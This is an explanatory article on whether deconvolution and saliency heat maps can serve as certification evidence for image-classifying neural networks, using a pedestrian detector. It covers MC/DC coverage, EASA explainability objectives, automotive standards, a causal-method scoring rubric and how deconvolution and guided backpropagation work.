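# Deconvolution and saliency heat maps as evidence in the certification of neural networks

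## What a certifier needs to understand about a neural network

Deconvolution and saliency mapping produce pictures of what happens inside an image-processing neural network. Deconvolution runs the network's operations in reverse, from the output of one internal component back to the image, to show the pattern that caused that output. A saliency map, or heat map, colours each region of an image by its estimated influence on one decision. Since about 2017 engineers have discussed both as possible evidence in certification, in which an outside body confirms in writing that a product meets stated requirements. The applicant, the organisation seeking approval, would show the pictures to the assessor, who judges whether the evidence supports approval. Whether the pictures help depends on what the assessor needs to understand, which is well established for ordinary software.

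### What certification asks of ordinary software

Aircraft software has to meet the DO-178C standard, and electronic systems in cars have to meet ISO 26262. Both set requirements according to how much harm a failure could do. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) groups the intentions behind such standards under validity, understandability and correctness. The specification has to be valid, so that engineers build the right system. The implementation has to be understandable, which in practice means that someone can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. It also has to be correct, which engineers show by extensive testing, using a coverage criterion to decide when they have tested enough.

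Suppose a conventional braking function has the requirement "brake if the radar or the lidar reports an obstacle". The program implements it with a line of the form *if A or B then brake*, which an assessor can locate. The assessor may ask for that line to be tested to modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the criterion with the same expression. A and B are conditions, and the whole expression is a decision. MC/DC requires tests in which the decision is both true and false, each condition takes both values, and each condition on its own changes the outcome. Three tests do this for "A or B": A alone true, B alone true, and both false. Comparing the first test with the last isolates the effect of A, and comparing the second with the last isolates the effect of B. A weaker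 criterion, decision coverage, needs only the first and last tests, which would not reveal that a programmer had left B out.

A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests under MC/DC, while testing every combination (multiple condition coverage) needs 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests and multiple condition coverage needs 1,024. DO-178B, the predecessor of today's aircraft standard, required MC/DC only for level A, its most critical class of software.

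The second purpose of coverage, which matters more for neural networks, is to support a claim that the software has no unintended functions. Tests written from the requirements can show that the software does what someone asked for, but they are poor at showing that it does nothing else, because they may never reach code that has no requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that measuring which parts of the code the tests exercised supports the claim by revealing such code.

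### A pedestrian detector

Suppose now that the braking function relies on a camera, and a convolutional neural network decides whether a crop of the camera image contains a pedestrian. The network has the dimensions of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) listed those dimensions in a table in a 2021 report with the company Daedalean.

The input is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer holds 96 filters. A filter is a small block of numbers called weights, here 11 by 11 by 3, and the network slides it across the image. At each position it multiplies every pixel value *x* under the filter by the corresponding weight *w*, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*:

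*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

The result is large where the image patch resembles the pattern in the filter. For example, a filter with two weights, −1 on the left and +1 on the right, gives 0.7 when a dark pixel of 0.2 is to the left of a bright pixel of 0.9. Swapping the pixels gives −0.7. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right, such as the edge between a dark trouser leg and the pale road to its right.

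The rectified linear unit (ReLU) then computes max(0, *z*), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Its output is called an activation. All the positions that share a filter count as one unit, so the first layer has 96 units, each with a 55 by 55 grid of activations. Max-pooling then shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. This makes the detector less sensitive to small shifts, such as a pedestrian standing a few pixels further left, but discards the exact position of the pattern.

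The next layer repeats these steps with 256 filters. Its inputs are the activations of the first layer, so its units can respond to combinations of edges, and each unit depends on a larger area of the image. After five convolutional layers, the last part of the network combines the resulting activations into a single number, the class score for "pedestrian". If the score is above some threshold, the car treats the crop as containing a person.

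Training sets the network's weights. It starts from random values, runs labelled photographs through the network and measures the error. It then computes a gradient, the list of rates at which the error would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers can also compute a gradient on a trained network, with the weights fixed and the pixels as the variables. The gradient of the pedestrian class score *S* with respect to pixel *i*, written ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ, is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Many heat maps start from this quantity.

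### Why the old criteria fail

No line of this program corresponds to "pedestrian". The source code consists of loops that multiply, add and compare, and the same loops would detect cats with different weights. What the network has learned about people is in its weights. The five convolutional layers alone have about 3.7 million of them, calculated from the tabulated dimensions. An applicant could explain any output by listing every multiplication that led to it, but EASA and Daedalean remark that such an account might not enlighten anyone and might not even be possible at human scale.

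The specification has changed as well. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes a shift from deduction to induction, because programmers used to write the rules and a training procedure now derives them from data. A requirement for the detector can set the distance at which it must find a person and how often it may miss one, but it cannot define what a person looks like, so that has to come from the labelled photographs. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020 and concluded that no certification method for machine-learning software yet existed.

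Cheng and colleagues argue that the coverage criterion MC/DC becomes either trivial or almost intractable, depending on the function a neuron applies to its sum. A smooth function such as the arctangent has no if-then-else branch, so one test case satisfies the criterion. With ReLU, every neuron contains a branch, and the number of possible combinations of branches grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The detector above evaluates about 650,000 ReLUs in its convolutional layers for each image, so there are up to 2 to the power of 650,000 combinations.

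The second half of that argument misapplies MC/DC. As Hayhurst and colleagues define it, MC/DC applies to each decision separately, and a ReLU is a decision with a single condition, which two tests cover. The number of tests grows exponentially when a criterion requires every combination of branches across the whole network, which MC/DC does not. In most programs, the ReLU also appears in the code only once, inside a loop, so a single photograph would exercise both branches many times. The criterion is therefore probably trivial for ReLU networks too, if one applies it to the source code as written. Cheng and colleagues' practical conclusion still holds, because meeting a criterion that one photograph can satisfy is no evidence of thorough testing.

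Other researchers tried to repair the criterion. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes versions of MC/DC for neural networks and proves that one of them is stricter than neuron coverage, an earlier and simpler measure. These versions treat each neuron in one layer as a condition and each neuron in the next layer as a decision, and the tests must show that every condition neuron independently affects every decision neuron. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) evaluates four such variants and expects measures of this kind to have a better chance of entering certification because they resemble what engineers already use. These measures restore a meaningful count of what the tests have exercised, but they relate neurons only to other neurons, so an assessor cannot learn from a full score what any of those neurons has to do with pedestrians.

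### Tracing neurons to features

Cheng and colleagues at fortiss, a Bavarian state research institute, pursued the same three aims of certification by different means.

| Aim | Conventional software | Proposal for neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understandable implementation | Fine-grained traceability from specification to code | Fine-grained traceability from neuron to feature |
| Correct implementation | Testing with coverage criteria such as MC/DC | Formal analysis against safety properties, without MC/DC |
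| Valid specification | Prototyping, design-time analysis, acceptance tests | Validation of the data as a new type of specification |

Formal analysis means a mathematical proof that covers all inputs in a stated range, whereas a test covers one input at a time. Validating the data means, for instance, keeping recordings of risky driving out of the data from which a network learns manoeuvres.

Neuron-to-feature traceability is the entry that needs pictures. The applicant would link individual neurons to the input conditions that activate them. For the pedestrian detector, the document might record that one neuron in the third layer activates on two upright edges about a leg's width apart, and another on round shapes the size of a head.

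This is a weaker link than the one it replaces. A conventional trace links a requirement that a person wrote to the code, whereas the new one links a neuron to a description of some images. Somebody still has to connect "two upright edges" with the duty to detect people. Traceability is also meant to expose functions that nobody asked for, and the list would have to be close to complete to do that. A neuron that activates on wet asphalt and raises the pedestrian score is equivalent to code without a requirement, and a list of only the neurons that are easy to describe would omit it. Cheng and colleagues ask for "confidence regarding the meaning of a neural network" but do not say how many neurons the applicant must explain, or how precisely.

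They write only one sentence about whether anyone can meet the demand: during their case study, they found that technologies such as deconvolution achieve understandability only partially. The remark deserves attention because they wanted the method to work, but it is thin evidence. Their two-page paper describes no deconvolution experiment, shows no picture, identifies no neuron, and gives no measure of what "partially" means.

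The case study was also an odd place to try deconvolution, for which the paper cites a 2011 work by Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus on learning image features. The network in the case study predicted motion on a highway from 84 numbers describing the car's own speed profile, the nearest vehicles and the condition of the road. Its output was a probability distribution over sideways speed and forward acceleration. Projecting a neuron's activity back onto these inputs gives another list of numbers, without the shapes and textures that let a person recognise a feature at a glance. Most of the case study concerns formal verification, which established the safety property for only some of the trained networks. The 2017 paper therefore describes what an assessor would want from deconvolution but leaves open whether the method provides it for images.

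### Checking single decisions

In the same year, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) gave pictures a smaller role in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*. Their example, a convolutional network that finds objects in camera images for a collision-avoidance system, is similar to the pedestrian detector. They build an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top claim is that the remaining risk from shortcomings of the object detection is acceptable. Narrower claims support it, for example that the training data reflect the environment in which the car will drive, and that the network behaves uniformly across critical kinds of situation.

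Burton and colleagues accept that code review and code coverage are hard to apply to a trained network, and they look for other arguments based on its internal behaviour. Saliency maps are one candidate. A person can use a map to check whether the highlighted region is a plausible basis for the network's decision. When the network fails a test, the map may also help to find out why.

They single out data leakage as the cause, meaning a hidden correlation in the training data that the network can exploit. If most of the training photographs with pedestrians also show a zebra crossing, the detector can do well in training by responding to the stripes, but it may then miss a person on a road without a crossing. If an engineer draws heat maps for the photographs that the detector got right and sees the stripes highlighted, that is a good clue to the fault.

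This proposal also comes without an experiment. Checking a map's plausibility by eye works only if the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computes, and Burton and colleagues do not test for that. They do not rely heavily on the maps, however. They list them alongside training-data coverage, uncertainty estimates, black-box tests and checks while the car is driving, and they expect each claim in the argument to rest on more than one kind of evidence. They also say that the new verification techniques will need to be shown to be effective.

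### Understanding parts and understanding decisions

Cheng and colleagues want to know what the parts of a network respond to, regardless of the input image, and Burton and colleagues why the network gave a particular answer to a particular image. In its guidance on machine learning, EASA makes the same distinction between item-level explanations of the trained model and output-level explanations of a single output. It lists pictures of filters and the inputs that activate a unit most strongly as item-level explanations, and saliency maps as output-level ones.

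The two kinds of explanation support different claims. An item-level account, if it were complete and true, could serve the purpose of traceability, since it would hold for images that nobody has tested. It would not by itself explain a given mistake, because a decision depends on how thousands of activations combine. EASA and Daedalean note that even someone who had seen all of a network's filters might not understand how they interact to produce an output. An output-level account is simpler and suits people without training in machine learning, but each heat map applies only to the photograph it was made from. Even with ten thousand sensible heat maps, the applicant needs a further argument, about how those photographs were chosen, to support any claim about a new one.

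Deconvolution produces each picture from one activation on one image, so the picture shows something only about that image. But an applicant would like to write "this unit detects legs" in a traceability document, which is a claim about every image the camera will deliver.

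## Deciding what the evidence has to show

Choosing the right picture is easier once the applicant has written down the claim. "The detector looks at people" is too vague to test. For the pedestrian detector, the applicant could instead write "In daylight crops that contain a pedestrian 10 to 40 metres away, the pedestrian's pixels contribute more to the class score than the background does." This claim is about outputs, so heat maps are at least the right kind of evidence. It also covers a stated range of images from which the applicant can draw a sample, and a batch of such crops in which the background contributes more would refute it.

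The applicant also has to decide who will read the explanation. An engineer looking for a fault can spend a day on one misclassified cropped image, an assessor has to judge the whole network, and a pilot may have only a few seconds. Regulators and standards bodies have published much about what these readers need, but little of it is binding.

### EASA's objectives

EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) is the most detailed text for aviation. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). The paper is guidance and, according to its foreword, not yet definitive. Applicants still have a reason to follow it, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document the agency uses to raise a particular issue in a certification project.

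Three of its objectives concern the choice of explanations:

- **EXP-01:** the applicant lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise.
- **EXP-02:** for each of them, the applicant describes what they need explained in order to support development and learning assurance.
- **EXP-03:** the applicant identifies and documents the methods that meet those needs, for the trained model, for its outputs or for both.

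The applicant chooses the method last, so starting with heat maps and then looking for a use for them reverses the order. EASA expects the list of readers to include engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. Pilots and other end users have separate objectives, under operational explainability. The other six objectives in the group, EXP-04 to EXP-09, cover a confidence level for each output, monitoring of whether inputs and outputs stay within their limits, and data recording. None of the six requires pictures of the network.

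EASA also lists which objectives apply again when an applicant changes or reuses a model. EXP-03 applies again in three of the four cases, so pictures of the old network will often not be enough for the new one.

Under EXP-02, EASA names three goals that explanations should at least support. It presents them as an anticipated means of compliance, which means it expects to accept them as a way of meeting the objective. Pictures can help much more with some of these goals than with others.

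The first goal is to strengthen the link between input and output. For the pedestrian detector, this would mean evidence that the person in the crop raises the score, rather than something that often appears with people. Heat maps can test this directly if the applicant chooses a sample of crops and counts how often the maps support the claim.

The second is to detect residual bias in the trained model or the inference model, the version that runs on the vehicle's own hardware. Detecting a bias takes less evidence than ruling one out. A handful of heat maps that show the detector responding to zebra crossings may be enough to start an investigation, but a hundred maps that show no such response do not prove that the network is unbiased. If engineers draw the maps with the trained model, they also need some evidence that converting it for the vehicle did not change the behaviour in question.

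The third goal, the absence of unintended behaviours, is the hardest to support with pictures. Structural coverage supports the corresponding claim for ordinary software, but neither heat maps of a sample of photographs nor a list of selected units can establish it for a neural network.

EASA's examples for EXP-03 include the item-level methods mentioned earlier and generative methods, which synthesise images. For single outputs, EASA lists saliency maps, pictures of the activations that one image produces, and local approximation, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. It calls these examples illustrative and expects them to change as research progresses. EASA does not name deconvolution, which does not fit neatly into either group because the applicant uses a picture made from one image to describe a unit. An applicant who lists deconvolution under EXP-03 should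 therefore state whether the claim is about the unit in general or only about its response to that image.

### Why performance comes first

All of this requires learning assurance, EASA's name for the planned work of showing that the data, the training and the finished model meet their requirements. EASA considers explainability impractical without the confidence this work provides.

The process is W-shaped, with one V for developing the model and another for putting it on the target hardware. For the pedestrian detector, engineers would first derive requirements and collect labelled photographs that match them. They would choose the architecture and performance measures, train the network and evaluate it on photographs they had set aside. Then they would convert it for the car's computer and verify it again there. Finally, an independent check would confirm that they had used the data correctly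 throughout.

It is sensible to put performance evidence first. If the detector misses one pedestrian in five, convincing heat maps for the other four hardly matter. However, EASA acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make the inner design of a complex model such as a neural network sufficiently transparent. Pictures could help fill this gap once the performance evidence is there.

EASA and Daedalean examined the gap in the project that supplied the detector's dimensions. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), the project's public report, covers work from July 2020 to May 2021 on a system that spots other aircraft with a camera. One aim was to survey explanation methods and identify which gaps in learning assurance they could fill, "if any". EASA's concept paper refers applicants to this survey, which separates methods that explain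 the system from methods that explain its outputs. Cima and colleagues conclude that the methods can contribute to learning assurance and to human-machine interaction. A disclaimer adds that nothing in the report creates an expectation about any future certification. An applicant can therefore use the survey to find candidate methods but cannot cite it as a promise that EASA will accept the results.

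### Aviation rules in preparation

EASA has begun to turn the concept paper into regulatory material and published a first notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), a notice from the Czech civil aviation authority, describes the proposal as detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. It is still a draft, so nobody has to comply with it yet.

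The proposal keeps the concept paper's focus on systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In *Navigating the Runway*, the trade publisher Halldale reports EASA as saying that the proposal also addresses unintended behaviour, transparency and uncertain outputs. At first, EASA would limit how critical a function an AI system may perform, and it would not allow a certified system to go on learning in operation. Without such learning, the network in service would stay the same until a controlled update, so pictures made during development would still describe it.

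The public accounts of the proposal discuss explainability mainly for end users. Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* describes a requirement for understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produces its results. The designer has to consider the information's relevance, validity, level of detail and timing. Some decisions need an explanation beforehand so that a person can intervene, while others can be explained afterwards. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, calls for a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context. For an assessor who wants to understand the network itself, EXP-01 to EXP-03 are more useful. The concept paper also remains usable for now, since EASA offers it as an aid to preparing approvals until rules or acceptable means of compliance are available.

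Some users want a stricter standard. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would require a nearly complete account of the network's parts.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses on 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to connect the general framework to the existing rules for each area of aviation. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave its date as 2026, but AVweb still described it as forthcoming in September. In June, EASA released a Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced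 automation" (Level 3), in which the human user may be remote or absent. The consultation on this draft ran until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

The industry standard is late as well. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on a document called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 the two bodies planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). By that June the target had moved to December 2026, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on certification and AI governance. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists June 2027 as the date for a companion document with supporting information. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks, predicts that regulators will recognise the standard as a means of compliance,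 which would make following it one accepted way to satisfy the rules. Until they do, an applicant has to agree on the evidence with EASA case by case.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding law, in force since 1 August 2024. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 13 requires instructions for use and enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limitations, interpreting its output correctly and intervening. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as an aid, and a heat map could be one. But both articles are about the people who use or supervise the system, and neither requires heat maps or an account of single units.

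The dates for these duties have changed. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed to amend both the Act and the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product.

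The Act does not apply most of its high-risk duties directly to aircraft and cars, but requires the EU to take those requirements into account when it writes future rules for each sector. For aviation, Article 108 does this by amending the Basic Regulation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. Any duty on aircraft or car makers to hand over explanations of a neural network would therefore come from their sector's own rules, and neither postponed date is a deadline for it.

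### What the car standards ask for

The main documents for cars are standards and guidance rather than law. A "normative" clause in a standard binds manufacturers that claim to comply with the standard or must comply under a contract or regulation.

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) goes through four such documents clause by clause to find out what kinds of explanation they call for. The authors work at NVIDIA, which supplies hardware and software for automated driving. The documents are ISO 26262 and three others that deal with newer problems.

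ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a detector may miss a person against a low sun even when the camera works perfectly. The standard calls such circumstances triggering conditions, and manufacturers have to identify them and work out which scenarios remain unknown.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, one annex treats explainability as a safety-related property. Elsewhere, the document describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness, causing an AI error that can spread through the system. Its normative clauses on safety analysis require manufacturers to identify the errors, faults and weaknesses in such chains. The techniques it lists for this analysis include causal Bayesian networks, which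 are diagrams of causes with probabilities attached.

AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, describes how to build a safety argument for a machine-learning component in six stages, from defining the scope to deployment. An applicant can use these stages to decide where each piece of evidence belongs, but the guidance has no legal force.

These documents put more weight than EXP-02 does on how a condition on the road leads to a hazard. A heat map does not identify low sun as the reason for a miss and cannot show how often low sun causes one.

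### A rubric for choosing methods

Priyadershi and colleagues turn this mismatch into a scoring system. They derive 19 criteria from the four documents across seven stages: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, monitoring while driving, and incident investigation. They then judge whether the output of each of six classes of method could satisfy each criterion, however well the method is implemented, and score it as "satisfies" (2 points), "partial" (1) or "fails" (0).

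Two of the six, Grad-CAM and SHAP, are common in work on image networks. Grad-CAM draws a coarse heat map from gradients at a late layer, and SHAP gives each input feature a share of the output. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have altered the output, and chain-of-causation traces are written reasons that a driving model produces along with its action. The two causal classes are causal tracing, which follows an effect back to its source, and structural causal models, which join variables with arrows from cause to effect so that an engineer can calculate the effect of changing one of them.

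| Method class | Satisfies | Partial | Fails | Points out of 38 (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

The causal methods have their largest lead in hazard identification, which has four criteria, illustrated here with the pedestrian detector in low sun. H1 requires a directed chain, for instance from low sun to washed-out legs to a low class score to no braking. H2 requires the size of the effect, such as how much low sun raises the miss rate. H3 requires control of confounding, because dark coats might be the real cause of the misses if most of the low-sun photographs were taken in winter. H4 requires the method to list the triggering conditions.

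With four criteria, the maximum is 8 points. A structural causal model satisfies all four and scores 8. The best of the non-causal classes, the counterfactual explanation, scores 3. The gap is the difference divided by the maximum:

(8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%

Priyadershi and colleagues call a causal method necessary at a stage when the gap is at least 30%. Incident investigation and data management also meet this threshold, with gaps of 50% each, and the causal methods have no lead at the remaining four stages. Priyadershi and colleagues find Grad-CAM admissible only at verification, and SHAP only at verification and safety requirements. Two earlier surveys of explanation methods for automated driving suggest that engineers already use Grad-CAM and SHAP mainly for model development and verification. Structural causal models did not appear at any stage in either survey.

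### How far to trust the rubric

What the evidence has to show depends largely on the meaning of "causal". Priyadershi and colleagues interpret the word as the computer scientist Judea Pearl does, distinguishing three levels of question. The lowest concerns association, such as how often the detector misses people in photographs with low sun. The next concerns intervention, such as how the miss rate would change if someone added low sun to the same scenes. The highest is counterfactual, such as whether the detector would have found this particular person without the sun. They place Grad-CAM and SHAP on the lowest level, from which no amount of engineering can answer questions on the higher levels.

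An engineer could read the same clauses as a request for a well-reasoned account of how a failure develops, supported by tests. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings would favour particular methods less. They checked that the three verdicts hold if any one score drops by a step, and the gaps never fall below 33%. This guards against an error in a single score, but a different reading of "causal" would change several scores at once. Their interpretation is plausible for the chain in ISO/PAS 8800, in which one thing brings about the next. It is weaker for H2 and H3, which they say they inferred from the clauses rather than found verbatim.

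The levels also apply more clearly to the road than to the network. Engineers cannot easily change the sun's position, but they can paint over a zebra crossing in a photograph, rerun the detector and see whether the score falls. This intervention on the network's input can test what a heat map suggests about the detector. Deconvolution is not among the six classes, and the 19 criteria are poorly suited to assessing claims about what a single unit responds to.

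The team ranked Grad-CAM last by reasoning alone. It tested three of the six classes on one NVIDIA driving system, using 1,996 recorded clips with seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog and excess brightness. It did not test Grad-CAM, which does not work with that system's architecture. The team also assigned all the scores itself. It plans to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring and says it will downgrade any verdict they contest.

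The trial shows that a method with a suitable output type can still give poor results. The structural causal model linked only three of the seven disturbances to a change in the car's path. With a looser statistical threshold, it also linked fog, but still not motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor. A plain comparison of clips with and without each disturbance found an effect for all seven. When the team tried to infer the root cause from later signals, it was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% it would have achieved by always guessing the most common cause.

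SHAP had mixed results. In one case, a brightness disturbance sent the predicted path more than 32 metres off as the car approached a stop signal, but SHAP ranked brightness only eighth among the possible influences. It ranked the right disturbance in its top five in about 53% of the comparable failures. However, SHAP was explaining a separate predictor of path changes, which accounted for only about 12% of the variation in clips it had not seen. The predictor may have caused some of the poor rankings.

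Priyadershi and colleagues accept that a method which fails their test can still be useful for screening, as long as nobody presents it as the main causal evidence. This is a reasonable way to use heat maps. An engineer can look through maps of missed pedestrians, suspect that low sun is involved, and then measure the miss rate with and without it. The measurement goes into the hazard analysis, and the maps explain why the engineer made it.

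### Matching the claim to the explanation

For the pedestrian detector, the claims an applicant is most likely to need pair up with readers and explanations as follows.

| Claim | Audience | Type of explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On a stated range of crops, the person drives the score more than the background does | Development engineer, assessor | Output-level: heat maps for a planned sample, with a count and a test of faithfulness |
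| The network relies on a spurious cue, such as zebra crossings | Development engineer | Output-level to raise the suspicion, then tests with the cue removed |
| This unit responds to legs | Development engineer, assessor | Item-level: pictures from many images, including images that could contradict the label |
| The network has no unintended function | Assessor | Item-level, covering nearly all units and their combinations; pictures of selected units are not enough |
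| Low sun causes missed detections | Safety analyst, assessor | Causal: a controlled comparison or a causal model, with heat maps for screening only |
| A particular fault led to this accident | Safety investigator | Output-level for the recorded images, together with a causal analysis of the whole system |
| This output is reliable enough to act on now | Driver, pilot or other end user | Output-level: brief and timely, with a confidence level |

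## Tracing a unit back to the image by deconvolution

To support the entry "this unit responds to legs", an applicant needs pictures of what activated the unit in many different images. Deconvolution produces these pictures one at a time. The term has two meanings, however, and Cheng and colleagues cite a paper about the less useful one.

### Two methods with one name

*Deconvolutional Networks* (Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) presents a way to learn features from unlabelled images. The model breaks an image down into small patterns placed at various positions, and is constrained to use few patterns. A stack of these models can analyse and synthesise images. *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011) alternates layers of this kind with max-pooling. The lowest layer captured edges, and higher ones captured edge junctions,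 parts of objects and complete objects. But these networks learn their own units, so an assessor cannot use pictures of those units to understand a pedestrian detector that somebody else trained.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, reused the deconvolution machinery as a probe, attaching it to a classifier they had already trained. The probe itself was not trained. An applicant would need this second method. It is probably also the one Cheng and colleagues tried, although their citation leaves this uncertain.

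### From one activation to the pixels

An engineer can use the following procedure to see what made a unit in the third layer of the pedestrian detector respond to a particular crop.

1. Run the crop forward through the network. At each max-pooling step, record which position in every neighbourhood had the largest activation. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
2. Keep the activation of interest and set all others in its layer to zero.
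3. If the layer has a pooling step, unpool: put each value back at the position that the switch recorded, with zeros around it.
4. Apply ReLU.
5. Apply the layer's filters in transposed form, which spreads each value over the patch it came from, in proportion to the filter's weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, down to the pixels.

The switches are necessary because max-pooling discards the position of the largest activation. If a neighbourhood holds the activations 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, pooling passes on 0.8 and the switch records the second position. When deconvolution later passes a signal of 0.5 back to this neighbourhood, the switch places it there, which gives 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.

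In the transposed step, the edge filter from earlier, with weights −1 and +1, turns a returning signal of 0.7 into −0.7 on the left pixel and +0.7 on the right one. On screen this is a dark pixel beside a bright one, the same edge that activates the filter. Where patches overlap, their contributions add up.

Each picture describes one activation, so Zeiler and Fergus made nine for each unit they showed. They found the unit's nine strongest activations in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and projected each one back separately. They printed each picture beside the patch of the photograph it came from. For one unit in the fifth layer, the nine patches appeared to have little in common, but the pictures all showed grass in the background.

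### Three rules for the ReLU

Deconvolution is closely related to the gradient and differs from it only at the ReLU. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that the two treat convolutions identically. Both methods also treat max-pooling the same way. Only the largest activation in a neighbourhood affects the output, so the gradient returns to the position recorded in the switch.

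A gradient calculation lets the returning signal through a ReLU if the input on the forward pass was positive. Deconvolution ignores the forward input and lets the signal through if the signal itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, required both and called the result guided backpropagation. For three ReLUs, the rules work out like this:

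| | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Third ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Returning signal | −4 | 5 | 6 |
| Gradient passes on | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Deconvolution passes on | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The second ReLU's input was −1, so it output zero and contributed nothing to the activation the engineer is investigating. Raising the input to −0.9 would still have given zero, which is why the gradient there is zero. Deconvolution still passes on the 5, and the next step adds the pattern of that unit's filter to the picture. The positive signal means that the unit would have raised the activation if it had been on. The picture can therefore mix patterns that were in the crop with patterns that were absent but would have raised the activation.

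The first ReLU was on, and its negative signal means that it lowered the activation. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both delete this negative signal. Springenberg and colleagues do so deliberately, to show what excites a unit. But the deleted signal could matter to an engineer looking for the cause of a missed pedestrian. If a railing in front of the legs suppresses the leg unit, the railing will not appear in the resulting image.

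*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel is prominent under guided backpropagation only if at least one path leads from it to the chosen neuron entirely through active ReLUs, with a positive derivative at every step. A pixel that switches off an inhibiting unit also raises the final activation, but its path contains two negative steps, so guided backpropagation leaves it out.

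A gradient value is the rate at which the activation changes with a pixel's brightness, so an engineer can check it by brightening the pixel slightly and measuring the activation again. Values from the other two methods are not rates of change, so this check does not apply to them.

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because their network had no max-pooling. It shrank its grids by moving some filters two positions at a time, so there were no switches to record. Plain deconvolution then produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no recognisable structure for higher ones. They explain that a high-level unit responds to many variations of a thing, and no single pattern can represent them all without information from a particular image. Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures with or without switches. An applicant whose detector lacks max-pooling can therefore rule out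 plain deconvolution for all but the lowest layers.

### What the layers responded to

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network, similar to AlexNet, on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The first layer's filters apply directly to pixels, so they can be printed as small images without deconvolution. In the second layer they saw corners and combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer units responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. The fourth layer was more category-specific, with units for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth showed whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

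They also followed units during training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, but the upper layers took 40 to 50. Pictures from an early version of a network may therefore be a poor guide to the upper layers of the finished one.

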